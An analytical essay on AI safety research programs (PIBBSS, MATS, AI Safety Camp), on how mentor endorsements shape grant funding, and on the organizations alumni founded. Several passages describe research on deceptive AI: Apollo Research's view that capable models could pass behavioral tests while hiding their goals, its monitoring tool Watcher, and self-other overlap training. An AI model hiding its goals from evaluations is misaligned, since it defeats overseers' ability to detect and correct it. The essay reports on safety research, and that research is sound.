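All fellows wrote reports at the start, middle and end of the program, setting out their goal, plan and theory of change. Each report also included a pre-mortem, in which the fellow imagined the project had failed and explained why. Unlike MATS's midpoint research plan, a pre-mortem in the first week gives a fellow reasons to drop a weak idea before doing much work on it.

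A fellow can still become an extender when the mentor advises but doesn't assign the problem. Martín Soto, whose mentor was Abram Demski, worked on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning anything. Soto looked for an algorithm with several desirable properties, found one that had many of them, and worked out where some of the others conflict. The problem belonged to an existing line of theory, whoever suggested it. Demski was impressed enough to give Soto a 20 percent chance of surpassing everyone else in alignment.

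### How much translation outside ideas need

Some outside expertise applies to AI almost unchanged. Legal concepts needed little adjustment because courts already handle cases against companies. Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law and a 2023 fellow, asked how courts could make AI developers pay for the risks they create. Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove it had been careless. But a developer can't pay for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over, and no insurer would cover one. Weil therefore proposes adding punitive damages, so that developers would pay more than the cost of the harm already done. His project is among PIBBSS's best known, which makes the program's difficulty in recruiting legal theorists look more serious.

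Matthew Lutz, another 2023 fellow, had studied army ants, which do things together that no single ant can do. He ran experiments on whether groups of language models might likewise develop abilities that a single, more powerful model lacks. The translation is much harder here because ants in a colony are close relatives that evolved together, while copies of a language model exchange text and have no such history. Research on ants can suggest which abilities to look for, but only experiments on language models can show whether groups of them have those abilities.

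PIBBSS found that about half of the projects in its first cohort dealt with the theory of agents, complex systems, or the nature of minds, and that roughly half of those gained momentum. Philosophers and complex-systems researchers already asked similar questions in similar terms, so PIBBSS mostly had to steer them toward the versions that mattered for alignment. Another five projects tried to apply ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology to machine learning practice. Mentors were less enthusiastic about these, the results varied more, and the successful ones tended to belong to fellows who already knew some machine learning.

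A biologist who knows that harmful mutations spread more easily in small populations might wonder whether something similar happens when a neural network learns. Training usually adjusts a single network repeatedly, so there is no obvious population. The biologist could treat the network's internal circuits as competing organisms, or treat repeated training runs as the population, and the two choices would lead to different predictions. Someone has to choose before they can test anything, and choosing well takes knowledge of both fields.

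A 2023 fellow similarly reported that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some may be useless for interpretability. This finding is useful, but it would be hard to build a career on results like it. It also suggests that PIBBSS faces two separate problems with distant fields. Social scientists are hard to recruit, though at least one had a proposal that needed little translation. Natural scientists are easier to recruit but often need more help with machine learning.

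### What the fellows produced

PIBBSS judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows in 2022 made interesting progress on promising research. It also believed that the fellowship made a significant difference to 12 fellows who previously had little or no exposure to alignment. Eight of the ten mentors who answered its survey thought mentoring was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. These are the organizers' own estimates, and they admitted that too little of the progress was public by the end of the program.

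They partly blamed academic incentives, because fellows who needed journal papers were reluctant to post early results online. Some work took longer. A project on how a learning system's motivation might change as it develops began in the 2022 fellowship and appeared at a cognitive science conference in 2024. PIBBSS was considerably happier with what fellows produced after it added the three reports and a closing symposium in 2023.

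Theoretical projects may need even longer. The organizer of Dovetail, a fellowship whose participants worked through mathematical theory together, observed that most AI Safety Camp and PIBBSS projects that lead to papers center on an experiment. A participant can form a hypothesis, train a small model and analyze the results within a few months. Judging programs by the number of papers they produce would therefore favor those with more experimental projects, whether or not their fellows had more original ideas.

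In 2024, PIBBSS ran the fellowship in London with more senior fellows and, by its own account, produced more work that was ready to publish. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into simpler features. He found that some features occur together far more often than they would if independent. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics, contributed to singular learning theory, which other alignment researchers were already using to study how networks change during training. According to PIBBSS, one mentor called some of the cohort's interpretability work "a 70th percentile paper" in its subfield, which is good for a newcomer but also means the work was in a subfield that already existed.

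About half of the 12 projects in 2024 involved language models, compared with about a third of the 18 in 2023. PIBBSS, which had always considered variety a strength, said it wanted a better balance of research directions next time. With cohorts this small, the shift could be chance, but it does show that a program can recruit more experienced outsiders and still move closer to what the rest of the field is doing.

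PIBBSS had more than 73 alumni by 2026. It lists Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford, Harvard and Google among the places where they have worked, and some have started organizations. It doesn't publish how many have worked at each, so there is no figure to compare with MATS's 80 percent. The same rate would also mean something different at PIBBSS, where a law professor who spends a third of their time on AI risk could be a success without changing jobs.

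### Affiliates and Kidd's comparison with MATS

As early as 2022, PIBBSS suspected that three months was too short for some people. It suggested a longer program, perhaps six months or more, for researchers who could already work independently and wanted to develop novel directions. The first affiliates started in January 2024, and later that year PIBBSS had six, each costing about $50,000 for six months. In its funding request, PIBBSS said it wanted to produce new research leads with their own research bets, rather than speed up agendas that already had leaders.

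Adam Shai is the affiliate whose work best fits that description. A neuroscientist with more than ten years of research experience, he applied computational mechanics, a theory from physics about what an observer must keep track of to predict a process. According to the theory, an ideal predictor's beliefs should form a particular pattern as it sees more data. Shai and his colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a process simple enough for them to calculate this pattern, and they found it in the network's internal activity. PIBBSS provided an experienced machine-learning engineer to help him, which it says significantly improved his experiments. He went on to found Simplex and was soon preparing to mentor MATS fellows.

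Shai's path suggests how the two kinds of program can depend on each other. An outsider spends years learning another field and months translating it for alignment research, and then newcomers in a mentor-led fellowship extend the result. PIBBSS saw this as a way to relieve the shortage of mentors.

Ryan Kidd of MATS gave PIBBSS $25,000 and explained why in a comment on the same request. He wrote that MATS selects fellows to fit mentors' preferences rather than for their original ideas, and that its curriculum teaches scientific skills more than how to find gaps in existing research, so he was not surprised that most MATS fellows are Iterators. He thought Connectors need about 12 to 24 months. Critics of mentor-led programs make much the same argument, but it is more credible from Kidd because he runs one.

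Kidd also worried that PIBBSS was moving toward mainstream interpretability, perhaps because that was easier to fund, and urged it to "embrace the weird". But theoretical work can stay ambitious while using current models. clem_acs, who led the PIBBSS fellowship one year, thought that fundamental research on agency and minds benefits hugely from close contact with experiments. Shai's work supports this view, since the theory was decades old and alignment researchers took notice because of the experiment on a transformer. Kidd's concern applies more to projects that start from an established interpretability method and bring in few outside ideas.

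### Teams around participants' ideas

AI Safety Camp began when Linda Linsefors, a newcomer who later took part in Refine, went to a conference in London in November 2017 to look for people to do AI safety research with. By April 2018 she and a few other volunteers were running a ten-day camp on Gran Canaria. They chose not to try to persuade researchers from neighboring fields to work on alignment, which they considered a very different project and which PIBBSS later took on.

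According to AI Safety Camp's account of its first camp, the plan was for participants to propose project ideas in four broad areas and then form teams around the most popular ones. Thirty-two people applied, the organizers accepted 25, and 21 were able to come. They formed five teams and spent about six weeks preparing online. There were no teachers, but teams could write to experienced researchers for advice, and some got comments on their proposals from people such as Owain Evans and Victoria Krakovna.

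This gave newcomers more control over their questions than any mentor-led program does. But with 21 people in five teams, a participant needed about three others who wanted to spend ten days on the same question. A MATS fellow with an unusual question has to convince one senior researcher, while a camper had to convince several beginners, who may be more open-minded but are worse at recognizing ideas that have already failed.

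Teams that chose their own projects could still extend other people's work. One team built on Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple environments for testing whether AI systems behave safely, and planned to submit its additions to the collection. Another worked on bounded rationality (how agents with limited time and computing power should reason) and received funding from Paul Christiano to continue. A third was writing a paper.

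The organizers wanted at least three participants to find funding or a research role within a year, and the camp met that goal in less than a month. This is impressive for a camp that cost €11,572, though people who succeed so soon after a ten-day event were probably close to succeeding already. At least two participants changed their career plans toward AI safety, and eight more reported greater motivation or confidence. The account was written about a month after the camp, too early to know whether any team's question led to a lasting agenda.

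### From open proposals to research leads

The second camp, in Prague in October 2018, had a similar format. According to AI Safety Camp's call for applications, groups of three to five people prepared online for seven weeks and then spent ten days together, aiming to produce a paper, a long blog post or a body of code.

The camp later grew much larger and gave some participants the title of research lead. In an appeal for funding, it reported that 130 people had joined 26 projects, on subjects from agent theory to copyright lawsuits. It also described a cheaper version for the following year, in which the organizers would help research leads for the first two and a half months and leave the rest to them. This suggests that the leads brought the projects and other participants joined them, although a team can also choose its leader after it forms. It is unclear when the camp stopped relying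 on proposals from all participants, or whether it ever fully did.

If the leads did bring the projects, problems at the first camp may help explain why. In 2018 the organizers accepted people on the condition that they found a team, which left everyone uncertain. The organizers also had trouble finding advisors. Busy researchers might not reply in time if the organizers waited until teams had settled on topics, but writing earlier risked contacting people with the wrong expertise. Recruiting leads with projects first would have solved both problems, because applicants would know what they were joining and leads could start looking for advice months in advance.

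How much ownership newcomers would have lost depends on how one measures it. In 2018 five teams formed among 21 people, so up to about a quarter of participants had their own idea become a project. With 26 leads among 130 people, the share would be a fifth. Most participants would have lost the chance to propose an idea and argue for it against the others, which is good practice in judging research even for people whose ideas aren't chosen. The leads may have gained more, because they could start with a question and recruit people who wanted to work on it. The camp was also six times larger by then, so comparing the two periods wouldn't isolate the effect of who proposed the projects.

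AI Safety Camp commissioned an impact assessment from Arb Research, a research consultancy. Arb's preliminary estimate was that the camp created one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. The camp looks cheap compared with PIBBSS, which estimated that one additional fellow costs about $30,000 for three months, whether or not the fellow stays in the field. But Arb's figure doesn't measure how many new agendas the camp produced, because it counts someone who joins an established team the same as someone who starts a line of research.

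In the comments on the appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, one reader estimated a more than 30 percent chance that funders had a good reason for declining to support the camp, and asked whether anyone had written the case against it. A past participant found it hard to see how the camp could do harm, since at worst people learn that they dislike one type of safety research. That is a reasonable defense of a cheap introduction to the field, but it doesn't answer a funder who thinks the money would do more good elsewhere.

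### Experts from elsewhere and people long immersed

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that new directions typically come from people who are already experts in another area. The exceptions he named, such as Buck Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger, had no PhD but had spent years absorbing alignment ideas at MIRI. He expected new ideas to come mainly from senior researchers, as in most fields.

His examples support this only weakly, because they are people who succeeded, and plenty of experts from other fields and longtime members of the alignment community have started nothing new. Hubinger's case also fits the rule less well than it seems to. Kidd credits Hubinger's years at MIRI with leading to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, but that paper appeared in 2019, only a year after Hubinger was a MIRI intern. He may have been reading about alignment for much longer, but a year among the right people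 might sometimes be enough to start something new.

PIBBSS's record gives a rough estimate of how often outside experts start new agendas. In 2024, Kidd's highlights from the program were Shai's computational mechanics, Weil's tort law and Soto's decision theory. PIBBSS had supported about 50 fellows and six affiliates by then. Counting all three highlights as new agendas, which is generous, gives a rate of about one in twenty. Other fellows may have started agendas since, and Shai's case suggests that doing so can take an experienced scientist well over three months, even with an engineer's help.

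## How a mentor's endorsement affects funding for independent work

Someone with a new idea for alignment may need a year or more to develop it, and needs an income in the meantime. Without an employer, they usually have to apply to a grantmaker who knows neither them nor the idea. An endorsement, meaning a senior researcher's reference or public support, gives the grantmaker some evidence about both. Former fellows can ask a mentor for one, but people who have worked alone may have nobody to ask.

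Funders have little time to investigate applications themselves. The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 and announced in 2026 that it was closing. According to EA Funds, which ran it, the fund made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000. Two weeks would be a long time to study a request of that size, and the funder might still not learn whether an untested idea will work.

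### What an endorsement is worth

Suppose 1,000 people apply for grants and 100 of them are capable of good independent research. (All the numbers here are invented.) Mentors endorse 70 of the capable applicants and 180 of the other 900. Of the 250 endorsed applicants, 28 percent are capable, compared with 10 percent of all applicants.

Now suppose all the applicants work outside the mentors' areas, where mentors recognize only 40 of the 100 capable people but endorse just as many of the others.

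| | Within mentors' areas | Outside mentors' areas |
|---|---|---|
| Capable applicants endorsed | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Other applicants endorsed | 180 of 900 | 180 of 900 |
| Chance that an endorsed applicant is capable | 28 percent | 18 percent |
| Chance that an applicant without an endorsement is capable | 4 percent | 8 percent |

A funder who supports only endorsed applicants misses 30 capable people in the first case and 60 in the second. Given the bottom row, a missing reference should also count less against someone with an unusual project, because mentors are more likely to have overlooked them.

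The drop from 28 to 18 percent depends on mentors being as generous about unfamiliar work as they are about familiar work. If they were more careful and endorsed only 90 of the less capable outsiders, 31 percent of those they endorsed would be capable. But 60 capable people would still have no endorsement.

If two mentors judge each applicant independently, a second endorsement raises the probability that an applicant within their areas is capable from 28 to 58 percent. If the second mentor simply trusts the first, the probability stays at 28 percent. Alignment is a small field where senior researchers talk to each other, so several endorsements of the same person probably contain less information than they appear to.

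### What a fellowship adds to an application

Ryan Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS tries to give its fellows credibility, though not formal accreditation. Fellows get a reference from a senior researcher, have passed a demanding selection process, and have usually produced a paper. The mentor who writes the reference also helped select the fellow and supervised the paper, so these three pieces of evidence aren't independent.

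Fellows who apply for funding often receive it. After MATS's winter 2023–24 program, the Long-Term Future Fund supported 71 percent of the fellows who applied to it. Pivotal reported in its call for early 2026 that 70 percent of the fellows in its latest cohort who applied for an extension had received funding, for up to six months. The share of the whole cohort that received funding would be lower if some fellows didn't apply.

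Neither figure isolates the effect of the reference, because both programs had already turned away most of their applicants and the fellows had months of work to show. A funder could learn more by having two groups of evaluators score the same applications, one group with the references and one without, and checking a few years later which group predicted better.

### How four funders use references

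The Long-Term Future Fund sometimes cited references when it explained a grant. In the fund's *July 2021* report, a fund manager was most interested in how a grant could advance an economist's career, because references had described him as one of the most promising researchers in his area. But applicants didn't need an introduction. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's head wrote that it had relied largely on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it supported. He thought full-time grantmakers rarely know a field well enough to believe in a promising idea that others overlook. Part-time grantmakers are also more likely to already know an applicant or the applicant's mentor.

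On the funding website Manifund, a mentor can also fund the people they endorse. Manifund gives experts called regrantors their own budgets, typically at least $100,000. Each regrantor can approve a grant alone, and the recipient can have the money in less than a week. Manifund encourages regrantors to find projects through their own networks and advises them to "fund people, not projects". It is more enthusiastic about Evan Hubinger funding people he mentored at MATS than about his grant to MATS, because the mentees have less money than MATS and are less visible to other funders.

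The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants to the investor Jaan Tallinn and other donors. Evaluators called recommenders state how much they value each additional dollar given to each applicant. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns to allocate money (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Donors choose which recommenders to rely on and can see the resulting grants before they decide how much to give.

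Oliver Habryka, who helped build this system, described its practical problems in a conversation published by Austin Chen of Manifund. He said the fund wants every recommender to read every application, and there can be hundreds. Applicants also need a smaller, faster "speculation grant" to be eligible for the main round, so someone with money to give must first decide to back them. An applicant whom nobody in this group knows is presumably at a disadvantage, even if the fund never asks for a reference.

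Lightcone Infrastructure made this preference for connections explicit when it organized Lightspeed Grants, another funding round, with Tallinn as the main funder. It chose about five evaluators for their reasoning ability and for having "networks including applicants/references". Evaluators who know many applicants can decide faster, but they know some parts of the field much better than others.

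It is less clear how Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, weighs references for individual researchers. Someone at the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) guessed that if the fund's grantees applied to Open Philanthropy, most would wait months for an answer or be referred elsewhere for lack of time. Open Philanthropy does sometimes notice what smaller funders support. Neel Nanda and Kidd gave $9,000 through Manifund for a 2024 review of AI safety research, and Open Philanthropy added $5,000 after one of its staff saw the proposal in a post by Manifund.

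### Grants to former fellows

The best-documented case is a grant to a team that included Jesse Hoogland, whom Hubinger had mentored at MATS. In 2023 the team proposed to spend six months testing developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training, especially at abrupt changes called phase transitions. The team's Manifund application cited preliminary results and a conference the team had organized, but the project had no other funding yet. One of the four core members, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had taken part in Refine, a program that aimed to leave participants with an idea worth funding for another six months.

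Hubinger, Kidd and two other regrantors gave Hoogland's project $143,200, including $20,000 from Kidd. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson, who works at Manifund, called Hubinger's knowledge of Hoogland the "sweet spot" for this kind of funding. Donors could already know that Hubinger was an expert, but only someone who had worked with Hoogland could tell them much about him. Richardson said he wasn't well placed to judge the idea himself, and gave weight to its endorsement by two other researchers, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth.

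The Survival and Flourishing Fund later gave the team $500,000. Manifund thinks early public comments by Hubinger and Kidd probably helped. Hoogland was "pretty sure" the grant had played a significant role, and said it let the team start months earlier. Richardson thought the later money would probably have come anyway. If he is right, the endorsement mainly saved the team time, which can matter a lot to people with no other income.

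The team became Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution and benefited from a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. In 2026 Manifund calculated that the original grant would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million if it had been an investment, more than the $5.2 million regranting budget to date. This figure measures how much later funders were willing to give, not how much the research reduced the danger from AI. If the first endorsement influenced those funders, their grants are also weaker evidence that the endorsement was correct.

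Other grants to former fellows were smaller. The ARM Fund, run by people from the Long-Term Future Fund, lists a nine-month stipend for independent work by Marius Hobbhahn, although it is unclear whether he received it before or after his time at MATS. Nanda gave two of his own MATS fellows two months' pay each to work on a paper explaining subliminal learning while the main program wasn't funding them. These cases show that a fellowship can lead to money for independent work, but it is unclear how often this happens, since none of the four funders seems to publish the share of its grants that goes to former fellows.

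### Unusual ideas and weak projects

Critics could reasonably say that funders who rely on mentors will favor work close to existing agendas. Mentors know those agendas best, and they endorse people they have worked with, most of whom chose a project in the mentor's area. Even a mentor with no bias against new ideas might hesitate to recommend one they can't evaluate. Some funders may also prefer established agendas themselves, which would add to the effect.

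The Timaeus grant is a counterexample, since Hubinger used what he knew about a former fellow to support an agenda that wasn't his own. A mentor can honestly tell a funder, "I don't know whether this idea will work, but this person will notice if it doesn't." Such a reference helps an unusual project because the mentor doesn't have to agree with the idea, but someone whom no mentor knows can't get one. Timaeus also had the support of three other regrantors and two well-known researchers, which is far more help than most newcomers with a strange idea have.

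Commenting on one grant, a regrantor, apparently Hubinger, told Manifund that independent alignment work without any mentorship "doesn't have a fantastic track record". He still backed the grant, partly because someone he trusted had recommended it, though his budget was running low and he asked other funders to help cover the cost. One commenter on a new funding platform said they had met people with "personality disturbances" who had received grants. A mentor who has worked with an applicant for three months is more likely to notice such a problem than someone reading a form, and can mention it in a reference.

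Funders should be less cautious when a success is worth more. If a good project is worth 20 times the cost of the grant and a bad one is worth nothing, a funder should support anyone with more than a 5 percent chance of succeeding. Taking the earlier figures as chances of success, applicants without an endorsement would qualify if they work outside mentors' areas (8 percent) but not if they work within them (4 percent). If a good project is worth only eight times its cost, the threshold rises to 12.5 percent, and a funder should require applicants in both groups to have an endorsement. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to return little or nothing and a few large successes to make up for the rest. On that view, funders should be more willing to support people without references.

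### Mentors and program directors who recommend grants

Nanda acknowledged an "obvious conflict of interest" when he funded his two fellows, because he had supervised the paper. He told Manifund that he wasn't too worried, since he wouldn't profit financially and had a noticeably higher bar for mentoring people than for funding them. That higher bar is a good reason to think the fellows were capable, but it doesn't rule out bias. A successful paper also improves its supervisor's reputation, and he may have overrated a project he had helped shape. The amounts were small and the disclosure was public, so any harm seems limited.

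The Long-Term Future Fund handled such conflicts through recusal. When it considered funding a year of independent alignment research in 2021, Hubinger took no part in the vote or the final discussion (Long-Term Future Fund, 2021). Recusal reduces favoritism, but the person who steps aside may be the one who knows the applicant best. Manifund accepts the risk of favoritism by encouraging mentors to fund people they know. Funders could get most of the benefits of both approaches by asking the mentor for written evidence and letting someone else decide.

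Kidd runs MATS, recommends grants through Manifund, and advises Pivotal, among other positions. When he supported a project to analyze the impact of AI safety organizations, he listed several of his affiliations and noted that the success of projects he funds probably affects whether he remains a regrantor. He paid only part of the cost, to leave room for other donors and reduce his conflict of interest. He said elsewhere that he would fund an independent evaluator for AI safety, modeled on the charity evaluator GiveWell, if he didn't have an obvious conflict of interest.

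Conflicts can also involve whole organizations. According to its chair, Asya Bergal, the Long-Term Future Fund gave MATS's early program $316,000 in June 2022. The fund later supported many MATS fellows. A funder in this position might judge the fellows generously because their success makes its earlier grant look better. MATS also raises money on Manifund, where Kidd and several MATS mentors have been regrantors. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kidd, personally donated to MATS, accepted its sponsorship for his podcast, and had served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He disclosed all of this to his listeners and joked about a circular flow of funds.

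Disclosure lets outsiders take these connections into account, but it is sometimes incomplete. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of the twelve recommenders. The other three chose to remain anonymous. Anonymity may help them judge applicants without fear of offending colleagues, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether they recommended money for friends or former fellows.

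One reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement argued that the main danger of conflicts of interest is biased funding decisions, rather than anyone earning a fee. The reader thought these conflicts were inevitable in a small field and acceptable if people recognize them. That seems right for grants of a few thousand dollars. For larger grants, a funder could require at least one favorable opinion from someone who has never mentored, employed or funded the applicant.

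### Other ways to judge an unknown applicant

A work test gives funders evidence that doesn't depend on whom an applicant knows. In the invented example, 780 people work outside mentors' areas and have no endorsement. If they all took a test that 60 percent of capable people and 10 percent of the others pass, 36 capable people and 72 others would pass. Someone who passed would therefore have a 33 percent chance of being capable, which is higher than the chance for someone with only an endorsement, even within mentors' areas.

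The test would be expensive. If it took ten hours and the funder paid applicants $30 an hour, testing all 780 people would cost $234,000 before anyone received a grant. A funder could reduce the cost by reading short proposals first and testing only the people it was seriously considering. A ten-hour test also reveals more about an applicant's ability to run an experiment than about their ability to choose a problem worth several years of work.

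Small first grants are another option. EA Funds has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which aims to accept applications at any time and typically make grants below $150,000. The new fund says a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens. In 2023, after six months of independent work, Joseph Bloom received a $25,000 grant from Manifund that paid for six more months. He released a widely used set of interpretability software tools and now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute.

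Kidd often gives much less. About two thirds of the nearly 80 completed donations on his Manifund page were for $5,000 or less. A grant that small might cover a conference trip or some computing time, but few people could live on it while developing a new agenda. Short grants, like short fellowships, also favor projects that produce results quickly. A funder could avoid this by renewing a grant if the recipient learned something important, even if the original idea failed.

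Some funders are making it easier to apply without connections. Habryka launched a funding platform called Lightcone Commons in 2026 and plans to stop requiring every applicant to first receive a speculation grant. Its evaluators will still choose whom to recommend, so applicants they don't know may be considered but still have a lower chance of being funded. Kidd is open to funding a revival of Refine, which could also help people with original ideas find someone to vouch for them.

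Public writing lets people build a reputation without a fellowship. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report announced $35,000 for Wentworth to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly that different minds tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts. The fund cited the large amount of high-quality work he had already produced and his influence on top AI safety researchers. The opinions of senior people still mattered, but Wentworth had earned their good opinion through work that anyone could read. By 2025, his own endorsement was among the reasons Richardson gave for trusting Hoogland's project.

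## Organizations founded by alumni of mentor-led fellowships

MATS points to several organizations that its alumni founded, most often Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex and Leap Labs. A new organization can have an old agenda, so founding one doesn't show that an alumnus originated its first idea. But if any of these organizations started with an idea that a mentor didn't supply, then mentor-led fellowships don't make everyone an extender.

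A continuation has the same questions and methods as the mentor's work. A variation keeps the mentor's problem but adds a substantial new part. A new direction starts from a central idea that did not come from the mentor.

### Two organizations from one stream

Marius Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland were both in Evan Hubinger's stream at MATS in the winter of 2022–23. The stream was about deceptive AI, meaning systems that appear to share their developers' goals while pursuing others. Hobbhahn had already done a PhD in machine learning and some independent alignment research. Hoogland says MATS set him up to become a technical safety researcher.

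Apollo Research, a London organization directed by Hobbhahn, announced in May 2023 that it would test AI models for deception (Apollo Research, 2023). Its researchers expected that a sufficiently capable model could pass every behavioral test while hiding its goals. They therefore planned to study models' internals as well as design behavioral tests, and eventually to combine the two.

Testing for deception directly is difficult and could be dangerous, so Apollo Research proposed testing separately for what a model needs to deceive strategically: goals, the ability to reason about how to reach them, and some awareness of its own situation. Apollo compared this to noticing that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but can't build one. Its researchers would first give models a lot of help, including extra training, to find out whether the models could deceive at all. They would then gradually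 withdraw the help, and later study which training methods make deception more likely.

Hubinger and another regrantor, Tristan Hume, gave Apollo Research $300,000 through Manifund. Hubinger wrote in a comment on Apollo's *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists* that his own ideal agenda for a new alignment organization would be "pretty close to what Apollo has settled on". He linked to his earlier posts on monitoring for deception and on basing safety evaluations on an understanding of the model.

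Apollo's first agenda was therefore a variation on Hubinger's. Hubinger had already written about the problem and about combining evaluations with interpretability. Apollo's founders added a breakdown of deception into testable parts, a plan to audit AI companies' models from outside, and their own interpretability research. Hume thought published work by Hobbhahn and his colleague Lee Sharkey had contributed significantly to research at Anthropic. The agendas may be similar because Hobbhahn got his ideas from Hubinger, his mentor, or because Hubinger picked him for already having similar ones.

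Apollo has since grown well beyond its original plan. It became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and set up a separate product team (Apollo Research, 2026). According to *Apollo Update May 2026*, one team studies whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against such preferences will fail. Another sells Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents as they work. A third works on the governance of AI systems that do AI research.

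In 2023 Hubinger worried that a small organization would struggle to get access to the most advanced models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch, reports a pilot in which six Apollo evaluators will work inside OpenAI, where they will be able to query versions of a model from partway through training and see relevant training records. That is well beyond the access Hubinger feared a small lab would get, though OpenAI can still withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons and limit the evidence Apollo publishes. Apollo hadn't said when the pilot would begin.

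Hoogland moved further from the stream's subject. MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* says that during the program he became interested in how AI systems develop as they train. He then helped organize two conferences, one on singular learning theory and alignment and one on developmental interpretability. The research agenda emerged from these conferences. It draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning that originated in statistics.

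Hubinger wanted to know whether a trained model is deceptive, while Hoogland's team asked how any structure, deceptive or not, forms in a model. An answer could help with Hubinger's problem, but Timaeus's first agenda was a new direction because its theory and method came from outside his work. Timaeus has since merged with Resolution.

Hubinger mentored both Hobbhahn and Hoogland in the same cohort, so neither the mentor nor the program's rules can explain why one stayed closer to the stream's subject. MATS also features two of his other former fellows, Johannes Treutlein and Nina Panickssery, who both went to Anthropic, where Hubinger works. Four people whom MATS chose to feature aren't a fair sample, but they show that one mentor's fellows can go on to different careers.

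### Simplex and Leap Labs

Simplex's founders are Paul Riechers, a MATS alumnus, and Adam Shai, who did his work on computational mechanics as a PIBBSS affiliate. Riechers's MATS alumni page, *Paul Reichers* [sic], lists him as a founder.

Simplex's first agenda was also a new direction. MATS's page on Riechers doesn't name a mentor, so there is no mentor's agenda to compare with Simplex's, but this hardly affects the classification because Shai brought the central theory in from outside alignment.

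PIBBSS and MATS both deserve some credit for Simplex. PIBBSS has the stronger claim to the agenda, because it supported Shai while he did the work. MATS has a claim to the organization through Riechers, and it still listed Simplex among its alumni's start-ups when recruiting for summer 2026. Adding the two programs' successes together would therefore count Simplex twice. Timaeus could also be counted twice, because one of its early core members had been through Refine.

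Much less is known about Leap Labs. MATS says it helped create Leap, which Jessica Rumbelow founded, and later listed it among its alumni's active start-ups. Neither statement describes the company's first agenda or names Rumbelow's mentor. Leap is therefore evidence that an alumna founded a company, but not evidence for or against the claim that fellows become extenders.

| Organization | Founder's fellowship | Source of the first agenda | Classification |
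|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Hobbhahn: MATS, under Hubinger | Problem and approach close to Hubinger's; testing plan and some interpretability work from the founders | Variation |
| Timaeus | Hoogland: MATS, under Hubinger | Singular learning theory; two conferences | New direction |
| Simplex | Riechers: MATS; Shai: PIBBSS | Computational mechanics | New direction |
| Leap Labs | Rumbelow: MATS | Not established | Unclassified |

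In both new directions, the founders took a mature theory from another field and applied it to neural networks, which is what PIBBSS hopes its fellows will do. A stream can evidently allow this, but neither case suggests that a mentor taught a fellow how to find such a theory.

### A new agenda inside an existing company

People can also start agendas without founding an organization. Marc Carauleanu leads a team working on self-other overlap at the company AE Studio. Foresight Institute's *Marc Carauleanu* defines this as a model having similar internal representations when it reasons about others and about itself. The idea came largely from the neuroscience of empathy, where some researchers think perceiving another person's state partly activates the brain's representation of one's own.

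Suppose a model is given two sentences, one about the model wanting to find a key and the other about Sam wanting to find one. Researchers record the model's internal activity on each sentence and train it to make the two patterns more alike, while trying to preserve its other abilities. They hope that a model that represents Sam much as it represents itself will be less likely to mislead him. But the training can't remove every difference, because a useful model also has to represent that Sam may lack information it has.

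This is a new direction, which Nathan Labenz called "quite off the map of what most people are doing" in his interview with Ryan Kidd on The Cognitive Revolution. Kidd replied that the project's originator was a MATS alumnus. He also believed that Cameron Berg, who was in the first MATS cohort with him, was running some of AE Studio's other neuroscience-inspired work.

It is less clear how much MATS contributed. Carauleanu's profile doesn't mention MATS, but it lists a summer fellowship on reducing the risk of deception at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, the group that started MATS. It also lists research on cognitive science and alignment funded by the Long-Term Future Fund and the Center for AI Safety. Kidd would know who attended his own program, but the profile suggests that the idea had several sources of support.

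A count of organizations would leave out self-other overlap but include several alumni projects that have no research agenda, such as AI Safety Connect, which brings diplomats together with people who work on AI safety, and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization. These projects may be very useful, but they aren't evidence of whether fellows become extenders.

### How many organizations alumni have founded

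MATS doesn't publish a count of the organizations its alumni have founded. In 2026, it said on its home page that more than 527 researchers had trained there and that some had founded organizations. The closest figure to a count is 10 percent, which MATS has described in three ways. In its call for the ninth program, MATS said that 10 percent of alumni who finished before 2025 had co-founded active AI safety or security start-ups. For summer 2026, it applied "around 10%" to its alumni in general and dropped the word "active". In a fundraising appeal, Kidd wrote that 10 percent of the pre-2025 alumni had founded "orgs or teams", which could include a team inside a large company.

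Ten percent of 446 fellows is about 45 people. That would mean about 45 organizations if each had one alumnus among its founders, or about 22 if each had two. The three calls and appeals together list only seven organizations: the four above, plus Atla AI, Theorem and Workshop Labs.

Even if half of the 45 founders started with a new direction, which is a generous estimate, they would make up 5 percent of all fellows. Timaeus and Simplex show that someone who has been through a mentor-led fellowship can start an agenda, but their existence is consistent with most fellows not doing so.

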